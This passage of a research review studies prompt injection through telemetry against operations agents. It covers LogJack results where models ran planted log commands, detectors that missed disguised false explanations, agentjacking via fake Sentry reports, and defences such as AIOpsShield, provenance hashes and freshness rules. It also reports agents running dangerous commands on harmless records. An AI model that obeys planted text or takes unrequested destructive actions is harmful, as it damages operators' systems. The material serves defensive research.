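None of the applications had a real fault. The attacker's failed requests caused the errors, so the correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending bad requests. The trials show that agents will accept a false explanation instead, but not how often planted text would displace the true cause of a real failure, when the agent also has genuine evidence to go on.

A real failure would also make the agent less likely to come across the planted text. In the checkout incident, 27 payments fail each second, which produces 8,100 error lines in five minutes. If an attacker added 50 lines and the agent read 100 of the 8,150 at random, it would have a 46% chance of seeing at least one planted line. This dilution is not a reliable defence, because an attacker can send more requests and the agent may search for the exact words the attacker chose.

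The researchers used another language model to decide whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's. For the final version, they checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes. With only 20 checked, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, though comparing two repairs is fairly simple.

Success in these trials also means only that the agent proposed the harmful repair, not that anyone carried it out.

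### Planted commands in cloud logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested whether agents would try to carry out a planted repair. He wrote 32 texts containing harmful commands and placed them in realistic cloud records, such as application logs, error reports and software build output. Some texts were obvious orders, while others looked like routine repair instructions. He also prepared ten harmless records for comparison.

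Eight models read these records and could issue commands through tools that intercepted every one, so nothing harmful ran. One set of instructions was to investigate and fix problems, and another was to investigate and report without carrying out any fixes. Shah tested each text five times under each set, which gives 160 trials per model per set.

The last column of the results table covers the report-only instructions, and the others cover the instructions to fix problems. A verbatim command is one that matched the planted command exactly.

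| Model | Ran planted command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records | Ran planted command verbatim when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% | 0.6% |
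| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Counting only exact copies of the planted command understates the effect of the planted text. Devstral ran the exact command in 15.6% of trials, but it ran some dangerous command in 57.5%, compared with 4% when the records were harmless. In all five trials of one planted text, Devstral cited the log as documentation of the fix and then ran the planted command.

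Six of the texts were designed to make the agent run the attacker's own code. When told to fix problems, six of the eight models ran such code at least once, and the other two, both Claude models, never did.

Disguising the command also mattered, although *LogJack* has only one clear pair of examples. GPT-4o resisted an obvious order in all five trials, but ran the command in all five when another text presented it as part of a standard procedure. This fits the difference Pasquini and colleagues found between orders and false explanations.

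### Telling the agent only to report

The report-only instructions reduced verbatim execution to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it works only if the model obeys it. Shah also recommends withholding the tools that make changes, which would prevent even Llama from running the command.

Shah counted the commands that agents ran, which doesn't show whether their reports were correct. An agent that recommended the attacker's repair to an engineer without running any commands would appear safe in the table. Pasquini and colleagues would have counted the same answer as a successful attack. A false recommendation is the main danger with a read-only diagnosing agent, and *LogJack* does not measure it.

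### Dangerous commands without an attacker

Part of the danger comes from the agent itself. When given harmless records with no planted text, Llama still ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials. Some of these records were closed incident reports listing completed repairs, which Shah included to test whether models would repeat the repairs. Doing so could cause a new incident even when the old report is accurate.

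Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of trials when given harmless records, slightly more often than when given poisoned ones, so its overall rate is not evidence that the attack made it more dangerous. However, it copied the planted command in 14 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, never copied a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 trials with poisoned records and in none with harmless records.

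The set of ten harmless records is too small for firm conclusions. Shah ran each record five times, so all nine of Opus's dangerous runs could have come from two records. The poisoned and harmless records also described different problems, which may have needed different repairs. A better test would run each record with and without the planted text.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Shah argues that noticing an attack is a separate ability from resisting it, and the comparison between models supports this. GPT-4o and Devstral noticed the attack almost equally often, in 15 and 16 of 160 trials, but GPT-4o copied the planted command more than three times as often. Opus noticed more attacks than Sonnet, but Opus copied a command at least once and Sonnet never did.

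Shah also points out that Sonnet noticed the attack in 115 trials and still ran dangerous commands in 31. These totals do not show that it did both in the same trial, because all 31 could be among the 45 trials in which it did not notice the attack. The same is true of Opus, which missed the attack in 32 trials and ran dangerous commands in 25. *LogJack* does not report how many trials included both noticing the attack and running dangerous commands, or define what counted as noticing.

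A model can notice an attack and still take part in it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed an address that would have received stolen data, but then tried to run the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. The model seems to have accepted the rest once the most suspicious part was gone, even though all of it came from the same untrusted source.

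An operator therefore can't treat a warning in the agent's report as proof that the agent ignored the attacker's text. The operator also needs to check the commands the agent ran and the evidence behind its diagnosis.

### Why detectors missed the planted text

Pasquini and colleagues paired their agents with three detectors that scan a model's input for attacks, and ran every line the system returned through them. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every false explanation, while DataSentinel, a research method, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text.

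Shah's results were similar. Prompt Shields caught one of his 32 texts, which was an obvious order, and Google's Model Armor caught none. A ProtectAI classifier also caught one but wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail does not inspect tool results, so it never examined the planted text.

Pasquini and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Detectors look for attempts to replace the model's task, whereas a false explanation supports the task. Developers also train detectors mainly on ordinary prose, which looks very different from telemetry. Shah's test favours the second reason for his own texts, because the detectors caught them once he removed the surrounding log format. But a false explanation that contains no instruction might still get past the detectors as ordinary prose, so changing the format may not solve the problem.

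Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI guardrails. Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a filter that replaces untrusted text instead of judging whether it is malicious.

### How far the rates apply to current agents

Both studies used models that were no longer the strongest available by late 2026. The rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 in particular are a poor guide to current products. The Claude models did much better in *LogJack*, which suggests that training can reduce the danger. However, neither study covers models released since mid-2026, and comparable trials of those models are hard to find.

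Shah's 160 trials also used only 32 handwritten texts, each repeated five times. He calculates an upper limit of 2.3% for Sonnet's true rate of verbatim execution by treating every trial as independent, so the limit is probably too low for texts he did not try. He also used simple, unvalidated patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, and he did not test any commercial diagnosing agent.

Even a low attack success rate may not protect a public service, because an attacker can usually try again. At Opus's rate of 8.8%, ten independent attempts would have a 60% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since some texts may work almost every time and others never, but an attacker needs only one that works.

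### Attacks on real products

Researchers have also found this weakness in commercial tools. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how text planted in logs could influence the Google assistant that explains them. An attacker could use the text to exploit the assistant's connections to other services or to trick the user into opening a phishing link. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers attacked a mock victim. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google has since fixed the problem.

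In June 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated a similar attack on coding agents that read error reports from Sentry, an error-tracking service. Sentry's reporting identifiers are often public by design, so an outsider can submit a report for a crash that never happened, whereas the records in the AIOps trials were genuine. The planted text looked like Sentry's own guidance, and the agents ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges (The Hacker News, 2026).

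SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed identifiers, and that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code. Both figures come from Tenet, which has released a tool against the attack, and the second may count agents rather than companies. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says that some agents ran the code even after being told to ignore it. Sentry added a content filter, but the filter doesn't stop an agent from treating other untrusted text as a command.

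Both cases were demonstrations by security researchers, not criminal attacks. PointGuard AI's *Agentjacking Shows Coding Agents Can Take the Bait* describes the Sentry attack as a demonstrated pattern, not a reported mass breach. Shah cites one real attack on a coding assistant, in which somebody hid destructive instructions in an extension for Amazon Q Developer, but those instructions arrived through tampered software, not telemetry.

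It is unclear how often criminals have tried to poison telemetry. A successful attack could look like an ordinary misdiagnosis followed by a bad repair, so the operator might never recognise it.

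## Removing untrusted text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues propose a filter called AIOpsShield in place of detectors. It replaces any text that outsiders could have written, malicious or not, before the agent reads it. An attacker's false explanation and a real customer's name both become labels such as "User#12".

### How AIOpsShield works

Before the agent goes into service, a setup program identifies the telemetry fields that outsiders can fill. It browses the application to find places that accept input, and engineers can add any it missed. It then sends requests containing a harmless marker string, retrieves all the logs, metrics and traces it can reach, and searches them for the marker, allowing for changes in capitals or encoding. Any field that contains the marker is untrusted.

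The program then derives a template for each kind of record in which the marker appeared, separating the record's fixed wording from its variable parts. In one error from the social network, the variable parts were the time, the type of error, an error code and a username, and only the username contained the marker. Ordinary code can derive the template if the record has a strict format. For looser text, such as error messages, a language model writes a pattern that a program can match.

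Real attack text may look nothing like the marker, so the program swaps the marker for random strings of printable characters and shows the model five such examples at once. The model has to try again unless the resulting pattern matches every example and picks out the untrusted value. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the patterns, because these tests can't guarantee that a pattern handles every possible input.

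Once the agent is running, its tool results pass through the filter. When a record matches a template, the filter replaces each untrusted value with a label made of a type and a number. The same value always gets the same label, even in later incidents, so the agent can still tell when one user caused 50 errors. The stored telemetry doesn't change, and engineers can look up the original values.

In the checkout incident, the agent would see in the filtered payments log only that a payment by User#12 timed out waiting for a connection. Filtering would remove any false explanation planted in the username but keep the error.

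### Listing the record formats in advance

The design depends on three assumptions: a team can list the record formats in advance, a program can parse the records, and the agent rarely needs user-supplied text. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini call the first two straightforward to verify and say the third needed testing. But the first two also have hard cases.

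An application contains a finite number of statements that write telemetry, so a complete list of templates is possible in principle. But a setup run can miss records that appear only during a rare failure. If payments logs the customer's name only when it switches to a backup database, a setup run on a healthy system will never produce that record, so it will derive no template for it. The record would first appear during an incident, when the agent is most likely to read it. A new software release can also make the list stale by adding record types.

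If an application has 132 types of record with untrusted text, and setup has an independent 99% chance of finding each type, setup has a 73% chance of missing at least one.

An attacker can benefit from the gap only by finding it too. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely after a thorough setup, because the defender can read the source code and the attacker knows no more than the defender does. This argument is reasonable for a team that searches its code for such records, but much weaker for a team that only runs the automatic setup, since an attacker may search for longer or happen to attack during a rare failure.

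### Parsing every record

Some records have little structure to parse. An error message may include whatever another program returned, or run over many lines. A value may contain text that looks like the end of the record, which makes it hard to tell where the value stops. The setup program prompts the model for patterns that withstand such tricks, but Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some applications may produce telemetry that no template can capture.

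The filter changes only records that match a template, so a record that should match but doesn't will reach the agent with its untrusted text intact. A stricter filter could withhold every record it doesn't recognise. This would protect better against attackers, but it would also hide any error message the team has never seen, and in a new kind of failure that message may be the best clue.

### Diagnosing a fault without the user's text

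The third premise is that the agent rarely needs user-supplied text. The clearest exception is a fault triggered by a particular input. For example, the payments service might crash whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. If one such customer tries 40 times, the filtered log shows 40 crashes for User#12. The agent can report that this customer's data seems to cause the crash, and an engineer can look up the name and notice the apostrophe.

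If 40 customers have an apostrophe in their names, the filter replaces those names with 40 different labels, and the log no longer shows what the names have in common. The agent may be able to tell that the payments service fails for only some customers, but it can't tell why.

A broken link is a milder case. If a page on the shop's own site links to a misspelled address, thousands of visitors request a page that doesn't exist. Because all those errors carry the same label, the agent can tell that a single address is responsible, but it can't see the misspelling.

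A label could include a few properties of the original value, such as its length and whether it contains punctuation. This would help with the apostrophe and leave an attacker little room to write an explanation. AIOpsShield's labels don't include such properties, so its evaluation did not test this.

Removing untrusted text does not work for support tickets. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a user's ticket can start the agent. The whole ticket is untrusted text, so replacing it with a label would delete the report that the agent is supposed to investigate.

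### The test against attacks

Pasquini and colleagues ran the automatic setup on their three applications. It produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the online shop. They then repeated their main attack trials with the filter on. The attack success rate fell from 90% to zero because the filter replaced all the planted text before the agent could read it.

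This is strong evidence that the replacement works on the fields that setup finds, because the templates had to match records containing real attack text, which is longer and stranger than a marker. It is much weaker evidence that setup finds every field that matters. The setup program reuses the attack tool's methods for exploring an application and generating requests, so both the setup and the attack would have missed any field those methods can't reach.

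### The effect on diagnosis

The researchers tested whether the filter removes useful clues by running the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on 12 tasks from AIOpsLab, a benchmark with more than forty fault scenarios. They ran each task three times with the filter and three times without it, with no attacks in any run. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 of 36 without it.

The table groups their results by type of task, with nine runs per cell.

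| Task | Solved without the filter | Solved with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: is there a fault? | 8 | 7 |
| Localisation: where is it? | 6 | 6 |
| Analysis: what is the root cause? | 0 | 0 |
| Mitigation: repair it | 4 | 4 |

The agent failed every root-cause run even without the filter, so the test can't show whether filtering harms root-cause analysis, the task that matters most for a diagnosing agent. The agent also failed every run of two other tasks, with and without the filter. On the remaining seven tasks, it solved 18 of 21 runs without the filter and 17 of 21 with it.

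Pasquini and colleagues correctly describe the difference as statistically insignificant, but a test this small could miss a moderate loss. The choice of faults is a bigger problem, because all 12 tasks involved either a wrong port number or an unregistered database account, and text from the application's users would rarely help to diagnose either. The result supports the third premise for ordinary configuration errors but doesn't test cases like the apostrophe.

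### Ways around the filter

Pasquini and colleagues say that AIOpsShield, which filters telemetry, can't stop an attacker who poisons another source or tampers with the agent's tools. If an engineer pastes a raw log line containing planted text into a ticket, and the agent later reads that ticket as a past incident, the telemetry templates may not cover the copied text.

Replacing the labels with the original text creates another risk. An engineer may find a report about User#12 hard to use, so a program might restore the original names before displaying it. Pasquini and colleagues warn in the 2025 version of their study against restoring the original values if another agent will read the output. In some systems, one agent diagnoses the fault and a second carries out the repair. If the diagnosis quotes a label and a program restores the text behind it, the second agent, which has permission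 to make changes, reads exactly what the filter hid from the first.

Because the filter removes only text, an attacker can still control which errors appear, and how many, by choosing which requests to send and when. An attacker who triggers a burst of failures just after a software release could lead the agent to blame the release, even though every record is genuine and contains no planted text.

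### Four defences for security logs

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, a May 2026 paper by Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang, compares simpler defences. They generated 200 artificial security logs for each condition, 120 of which recorded an attack, and planted text in one untrusted field of each of those 120. The model, gpt-4o-mini, had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text counted as successful if the model called the malicious event harmless, played it down or advised doing nothing.

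The researchers compared four modes:

- no defence, with the log pasted into the prompt;
- marked fields, with tags around each value and a warning that values are data, not instructions;
- marked fields plus a scrubber that deletes suspicious phrases;
- marked fields plus answers restricted to a few fixed options.

Of the four kinds of planted text tested, direct orders rarely worked, and orders disguised as encoded data never did. False claims of authority and text that imitated the system's own formatting were much more effective. The last column averages the published rates for only these two kinds.

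| Defence | Average success, all planted text | Average success, the two effective kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Marked fields and scrubber | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Marked fields and restricted answers | 11.8% | 23.5% |

Restricting the answers had the best overall average only because it stopped nearly all the direct orders. Against the more effective kinds of text, it did about as well as the scrubber. It did worse than marked fields in one case, where false claims of authority made the model classify 33% of malicious logs as harmless, compared with 15% for marked fields alone.

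Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. With no defence, imitated formatting succeeded in 96% of them, usually because the model omitted the attack or softened its description without calling the log harmless. This result is more worrying for incident diagnosis because a diagnosing agent's report resembles a summary more than a classification.

OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024 as a small, cheap model, so its success rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Such numbers age quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier published findings, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification with no defence, but the actual rate was zero. Results for current models may differ as much from those for gpt-4o-mini, and Shah's eight models varied too widely for one model's results to be a good guide to another's. The finding most likely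 to last is that a defence can work well against obvious orders and still fail against text that imitates a trusted source.

### When the untrusted text is the evidence

None of the four modes replaced whole fields as AIOpsShield does. The scrubber looks for suspicious phrases, so it has the same weakness as a detector. Replacing whole fields would have removed the planted text, but also much of the evidence. An attempt to inject database commands into a website, for example, is often visible only in the web address or form data the attacker sent. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems that investigate security incidents, but their filter may not transfer as easily because those systems need the text it removes.

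A team could have ordinary code search the raw fields for known attack patterns and give the model only the result. This keeps the attacker's words out of the prompt, but the code can find only patterns that somebody has already described.

Manivannan and Alharthi propose keeping the untrusted text but limiting its length, neutralising special characters, marking where it begins and ends, and telling the model to treat it as data. The code that links related events would never use the raw text. Nobody has tested this design. Pandey and Bhujang tested similar marked fields, and the two effective kinds of text still succeeded about a third of the time, so marking alone was not enough for that model. A tight length limit might help, since a convincing false explanation needs some space.

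### Attackers who know the filter

No published study appears to have tested AIOpsShield against an attacker who knows how it works. The attack tool in the trials followed a fixed strategy, but Pasquini and colleagues say that its public version has more adaptive methods, so a harder test should be possible. A convincing test would have one team set up the filter and another attack it, give the attackers the templates, and include real failures that produce unusual records.

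The closest available result comes from *HunterAgent* (2026), which describes a different kind of system, one that reconstructs an intrusion from logs. Its evaluation includes attackers who know the system's method. When they added forged network records equal to 5% of a day's volume, the system's F1 score, which combines the share of its findings that were correct with the share of true ones it found, fell from 85.7 to 81.0, mostly because of false findings. When they instead suppressed 10% of one type of record, the score fell to 82.2. These losses are modest, but the attackers did not try to get text past a filter, so the result gives little indication of how AIOpsShield would perform.

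## Provenance checks and freshness rules

Filtering removes text that outsiders could have written, but a filtered record can still come from the wrong machine or describe the system as it was last month. A provenance check examines where a piece of evidence came from, who could have written its content and whether anyone has altered it. A freshness rule specifies when evidence needs a new check before use, either because it is too old or because too much has changed since it was recorded.

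### What a provenance check records

The program that fetches evidence for the agent can save a few facts about each result. The table shows them for a search of the payments log in the checkout incident.

| Field | Entry for the payments log | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The log store's records for payments | The lines came from another service |
| Collection time | 14:07:10 | Somebody changed the system after the search |
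| Query | Errors from 14:00 to 14:07 | The search covered the wrong period |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the returned lines | The lines changed after collection |
| Scope | All running copies of payments | The lines came from only some copies |

A content hash is a short string computed from the content. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so an investigator can detect a change by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the stored one. This helps only if an attacker can't also replace the stored hash. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the previous record. An attacker who altered one record would have to recompute the hashes in every later record to hide the change. Their design also keeps the chain in a store that the agent can't modify, because an attacker may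 be able to influence what the agent writes.

If all these checks pass, the evidence came from the named source in answer to the named query, and nobody has altered it since collection, but its content may still be false. In network trials, Zhang and colleagues showed that authentic evidence can point to a false conclusion. They note that a signature can identify who issued a record but can't show that the issuer reported truthfully. A hash can't show that the data is correct either. If the collector stored query times in the wrong unit, the hash will still match.

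The agent also needs to get provenance information from a source that an attacker can't write to. A username can contain a claim that the text comes from an official change record. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a simple provenance check trusted statements about provenance inside the tool's output. A single planted line defeated the check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to tie each result to the call that produced it. In the checkout incident, the program that searched the payments log would label everything it returned as payments log content, whatever the username contained.

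### EvidenceNet

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested provenance and freshness checks in EvidenceNet, a system that decides whether a group of agents has successfully changed a network. Each agent controls one router, so no agent can observe the whole network. A fixed list gives the observations needed to show that the change worked. Each entry specifies which router must supply the observation, the exact command to run, the result that counts as success, and a freshness rule.

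After the change, ordinary code runs the commands and saves each output with its source, time and hash. It also keeps a counter that goes up after every successful configuration command. An observation made at an earlier count is stale, even if it is recent. A set of fixed rules, called the gate, then checks that every required observation is present, current, unaltered and from the right router. A language model, called the verifier, also reviews the evidence. It can block approval but can't overrule a rejection by the gate.

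The experiment repeated one successful run from each of three tasks three times under each of five conditions. It compared EvidenceNet with a judge that assessed only the content of the observations, and with the gate alone. The last three columns show how many of the nine cases per condition each method accepted.

| Evidence | Did the network work? | Content-only judge | Gate alone | Gate and verifier |
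|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Another record substituted | Yes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept from before a fault | No | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The content-only judge accepted all 27 cases with wrong-source, substituted or stale evidence, and the gate rejected all 27. Adding the verifier changed none of the decisions.

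The network worked in 18 of the judge's 27 mistakes. In the other nine, stale evidence led the judge to approve a broken network. The judge could interpret current readings, since it rejected the broken network every time it received them. It made mistakes because nothing in the evidence showed where or when it was collected.

A separate experiment tested whether the verifier could catch defects that the gate had no rules for. The researchers made 24 altered sets of evidence, each with one of four defects: an outdated snapshot, output from a command not on the list, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw output. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each reviewed every set three times and accepted all of them every time. A short rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six unaltered sets, but the researchers had written it for those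 four defects. The experiment supports writing a rule for any defect a team can define precisely. It provides no evidence that these two models would catch the remaining defects, although stronger models might.

The evaluation used only six tasks on small networks running one version of one routing program, and the 27 bad cases came from only three original runs. The gate's rules prohibit wrong-source, substituted and stale evidence, so the result shows that the rules worked as designed, not how common such errors are. EvidenceNet also assumes that routers report their true state, and the evaluation did not test forged readings. It further assumes that every configuration change goes through its own software, so it would not detect a change an engineer made directly on a router.

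EvidenceNet checks the outcome of a change rather than finding the cause of an incident, so its closest equivalent in incident response is checking a repair. In another 45 runs, EvidenceNet's decision matched the true state of the network every time, while a method that used only the records of executed commands rejected all 32 successful changes. A record that a command ran is not evidence of its effect, so in the checkout incident, a log entry for restoring the pool to 100 connections would not show that checkouts had recovered.

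### Tracing a conclusion back to its evidence

After a wrong diagnosis, an investigator will want to know which piece of evidence misled the agent, but many audit records list only the names of the agent's operations and their order. Leong (2026) shows in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* that such records are not enough, in general, to identify that evidence.

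Leong studied attacks that plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory so that the agent later emails information to the attacker. Suppose a log shows that the agent recalled a fact, drafted an email and sent it. The recalled fact may have been the planted instruction, or it may have been harmless and the software around the agent may have inserted the instruction directly into the prompt. Both histories produce the same log, so no analysis of that log can distinguish them.

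In 12 of the 40 successful attacks in Leong's experiments where the planted instruction arrived through the prompt, the agent first recalled harmless facts from memory. The logs therefore contained a recall followed by an email, even though the instruction had not come from the recalled facts. The same pattern appeared in roughly 25% to 58% of harmless sessions, depending on the test condition.

The same ambiguity can occur in incident diagnosis. A log might show that the agent read the runbook, the payments log and the change record, then recommended switching to the backup database. Either the old runbook or a planted username may have prompted that recommendation.

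Logging more than an operation's name helps narrow down what influenced the agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes a log that mentions an action from one that contains enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, a log may note that the agent queried a database but omit the query and the returned data. Du and colleagues recommend logging every tool call with its arguments and return value. An investigator could then find that a failover was mentioned only in the runbook. But if it was also mentioned in the planted username, even a complete log would not show which text influenced the agent.

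*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a stock-trading system that did not save a complete record of which version produced each recommendation. The system performed badly for part of 2026 and then recovered. Its code and settings changed during the bad period, mostly through work by language-model agents under human direction. Liu and Chen therefore could not establish that a single fixed version had failed and recovered, or identify a unique technical cause. They add that a complete record alone would not have settled the cause, because knowing which version made a recommendation does not show what would have happened with another version.

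*StateWise* (2026) describes a way to test a single record's influence. The method removes or changes that record, holds the rest of the input fixed and compares the actions the agent proposes. It then checks whether an influential record is still valid for that action.

Past logs can't always replace such a test. According to *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), logs can't show the value of an item that the agent retrieved in every run, because there are no runs without it for comparison. The same problem would affect a runbook page that ranks first in every payments incident, so an investigator would have to rerun some of those incidents without the page to measure its value.

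Detailed records can still help locate faults. Shah and Kathrotia built software that records what moves between an agent's tools, prompt and memory. It labels the source of each piece and links each output to its inputs. They tested it on 240 runs, half with a fault they had introduced. The full records were enough to locate the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls. Without the source labels and links, the rate fell to 48.3%.

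The records averaged 524 bytes, and most types took about 12 to 22 microseconds to write, so storage and speed are weak reasons not to keep them. The accuracy is probably lower for faults that nobody anticipated, because Shah and Kathrotia chose six kinds of fault and designed records to expose them. There is also no agreed way to compare such systems yet. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists trace completeness and provenance accuracy among the properties that still lack measures.

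Engineers can also check a diagnosis against the records before acting on it. *Log-Insight* (2026) presents a deployed system whose reports list the exact log patterns and percentages behind each hypothesis. In one example, one machine's address appeared in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. Engineers could confirm this in the log database, and they named this openness as the main reason they adopted the system. Their feedback was informal and does not show that the reports reduced wrong diagnoses. The percentages also show only an association, which an attacker could create by choosing which requests fail.

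### Age limits and change-based rules

A freshness rule can set a maximum age for evidence, or it can reject evidence as soon as something relevant changes. An age limit needs only a timestamp, while a change-based rule also needs a record of changes and a way to link each change to the evidence it affects.

A team benefits from using both an age limit and a change-based rule. Suppose a reading at 14:01 in the checkout incident shows that the pool has 100 connections. Under a ten-minute age limit, the agent could still use that reading at 14:05, even though the pool was cut at 14:02. A change-based rule would reject it at 14:02. But if an engineer had reduced the pool by hand and left no record, the change-based rule would accept the old reading indefinitely, while the age limit would reject it after 14:11.

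The difference is larger for runbooks, which can stay in use for years. For illustration, suppose each deployment (the release of new software or settings) has an independent 2% chance of breaking a step in a particular runbook. The probability that the runbook is still intact after n deployments is then 0.98ⁿ.

| Time since the last test of the runbook | Chance it is intact with five deployments a week | Chance it is intact with one deployment a month |
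|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 67% | 98% |
| 13 weeks | 27% | 94% |
| 26 weeks | 7% | 89% |
| 52 weeks | 0.5% | 78% |

If every runbook had an age limit of 13 weeks, the agent could rely on a runbook for the fast-changing service that had only a 27% chance of being intact, and it would have to discard one for the slow-changing service that had a 94% chance. A limit based on deployments treats the two services more consistently. To keep the chance at 90% or above, the team would test each runbook after every five deployments, which means once a week for the fast-changing service and once every five months for the slow-changing one.

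Testing after every deployment would be safer but wasteful. Over 26 weeks, the team with five deployments a week would run 130 tests and find between two and three breaks on average. EvidenceNet is similarly wasteful, because it treats all earlier observations as stale after each successful configuration command, including unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest linking each observation to the settings that could make it false. They have not tested this, and they warn that it requires tracking every indirect effect. If the system misses one, it will accept stale evidence.

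### EA-Graph

Hsu and colleagues built this finer kind of tracking into EA-Graph, a memory for coding agents. When an agent verifies a claim about a program, EA-Graph saves a hash of each specific value the claim depends on, such as a single entry in a table of prices. If the program refers to that entry by several names, EA-Graph traces them all to the original definition. It later recomputes the hashes and treats the claim as stale if any have changed.

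EA-Graph grades evidence as proven, partial or unknown, and separately as fresh or stale. A conclusion that depends on several facts gets the grade of the weakest one. A language model's proposal can't count as proven until ordinary code or an observation confirms it.

If any fact behind an answer is stale, EA-Graph withholds the answer and lists what changed. It does this even if the original evidence was proven, because an agent could still use a stale fact that carried a warning. That concern is reasonable, since models in the experiment on outdated documents often followed advice they had labelled superseded.

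In the test, a generated program was updated, and an agent had to sort 96 earlier claims about it into unaffected, affected and unprovable. The agent had EA-Graph's records, ordinary written notes from the same verification, or no records. The table shows the median score over seven programs, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of flagged claims that needed flagging with the share of claims needing flagging that the agent found.

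| Records available to the agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EA-Graph | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Written notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| None | 0.286 | 1.000 |

Haiku did better with EA-Graph than without it on all seven programs. It did no better with written notes than with no records, apparently because the notes described where the agent had checked a claim but not the value it had found. Sonnet's results don't establish a benefit, because it could usually work out what had changed from the old values still in its working copy of the program. An agent in a live incident may not have such a copy.

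Refusal did not always determine what the agent did next. In one session, EA-Graph returned exactly the right list, but Haiku's reasoning led it to reject most of the entries, and it reported only 22% of the claims it should have flagged. In another, Haiku sorted every claim correctly, but its rewrite of the program then reduced the number of passing tests from 520 to 0.

The experiment also tested only the hashes, the refusal and the "unprovable" label. Every claim in it started as proven, so the partial and unknown grades and the rule about the weakest fact remain untested.

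Much of the method could carry over to runbooks. When engineers test the old failover procedure, they could save a hash of the setting that names the payments database. The migration would change that setting, so the next search would withhold the procedure and give the reason. The same check would suit topology records and configuration, which stay the same until somebody changes them. Query times and error counts change constantly, so they need an age limit instead.

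The hardest part would be listing everything a procedure depends on. If the failover also relies on the backup copy's address and nobody saved a hash of that address, a change to it would produce no warning. Hsu and colleagues can compare the saved hashes with the values the program's code reads. A runbook written in ordinary language has no code to compare the hashes with, so somebody would have to compile the list of dependencies by hand.

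EA-Graph separates a claim from the thing it describes, so an agent can withdraw a claim that some code is correct without deleting the code. This separation would also be useful for runbooks. A team could stop the diagnosis agent from relying on a stale runbook but keep the page, since an engineer may still need its warnings or be able to repair one broken step.

### Advice that still needs testing

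Operations researchers recommend many similar checks but have not measured their effect on diagnosis. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recommends labelling each fact given to the agent with the affected component, the period covered, the query and the level of confidence, and linking it to the original record. It also recommends recording which software version produced the evidence, because log formats change between releases and an agent could mistake a new format for a change in the service's behaviour.

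For runbooks, Zhao and colleagues recommend storing the services and versions each page applies to, its owner, when someone last validated it and the conditions it assumes. They found no report of an agent memory system that reliably expires old entries or accepts new ones only after a verified outcome. Du and colleagues recommend keeping the provenance of new shared knowledge, treating it as authoritative only after evaluation, expert review and approval, and maintaining version numbers and a way to undo changes.

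Little research supports such advice. Bilal and colleagues surveyed 185 sources, but only 28 directly evaluated a language model on network or IT operations, and only one of those was mainly about security. Most of the remaining sources came from conventional operations or other fields. The advice is sensible, because hashes, version numbers and expiry dates have long been useful in ordinary software, but no published study appears to show how much any of it improves a diagnosing agent's accuracy.

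### Both checks in the checkout incident

The table applies both kinds of check to the evidence in the checkout incident. The time limits are illustrative.

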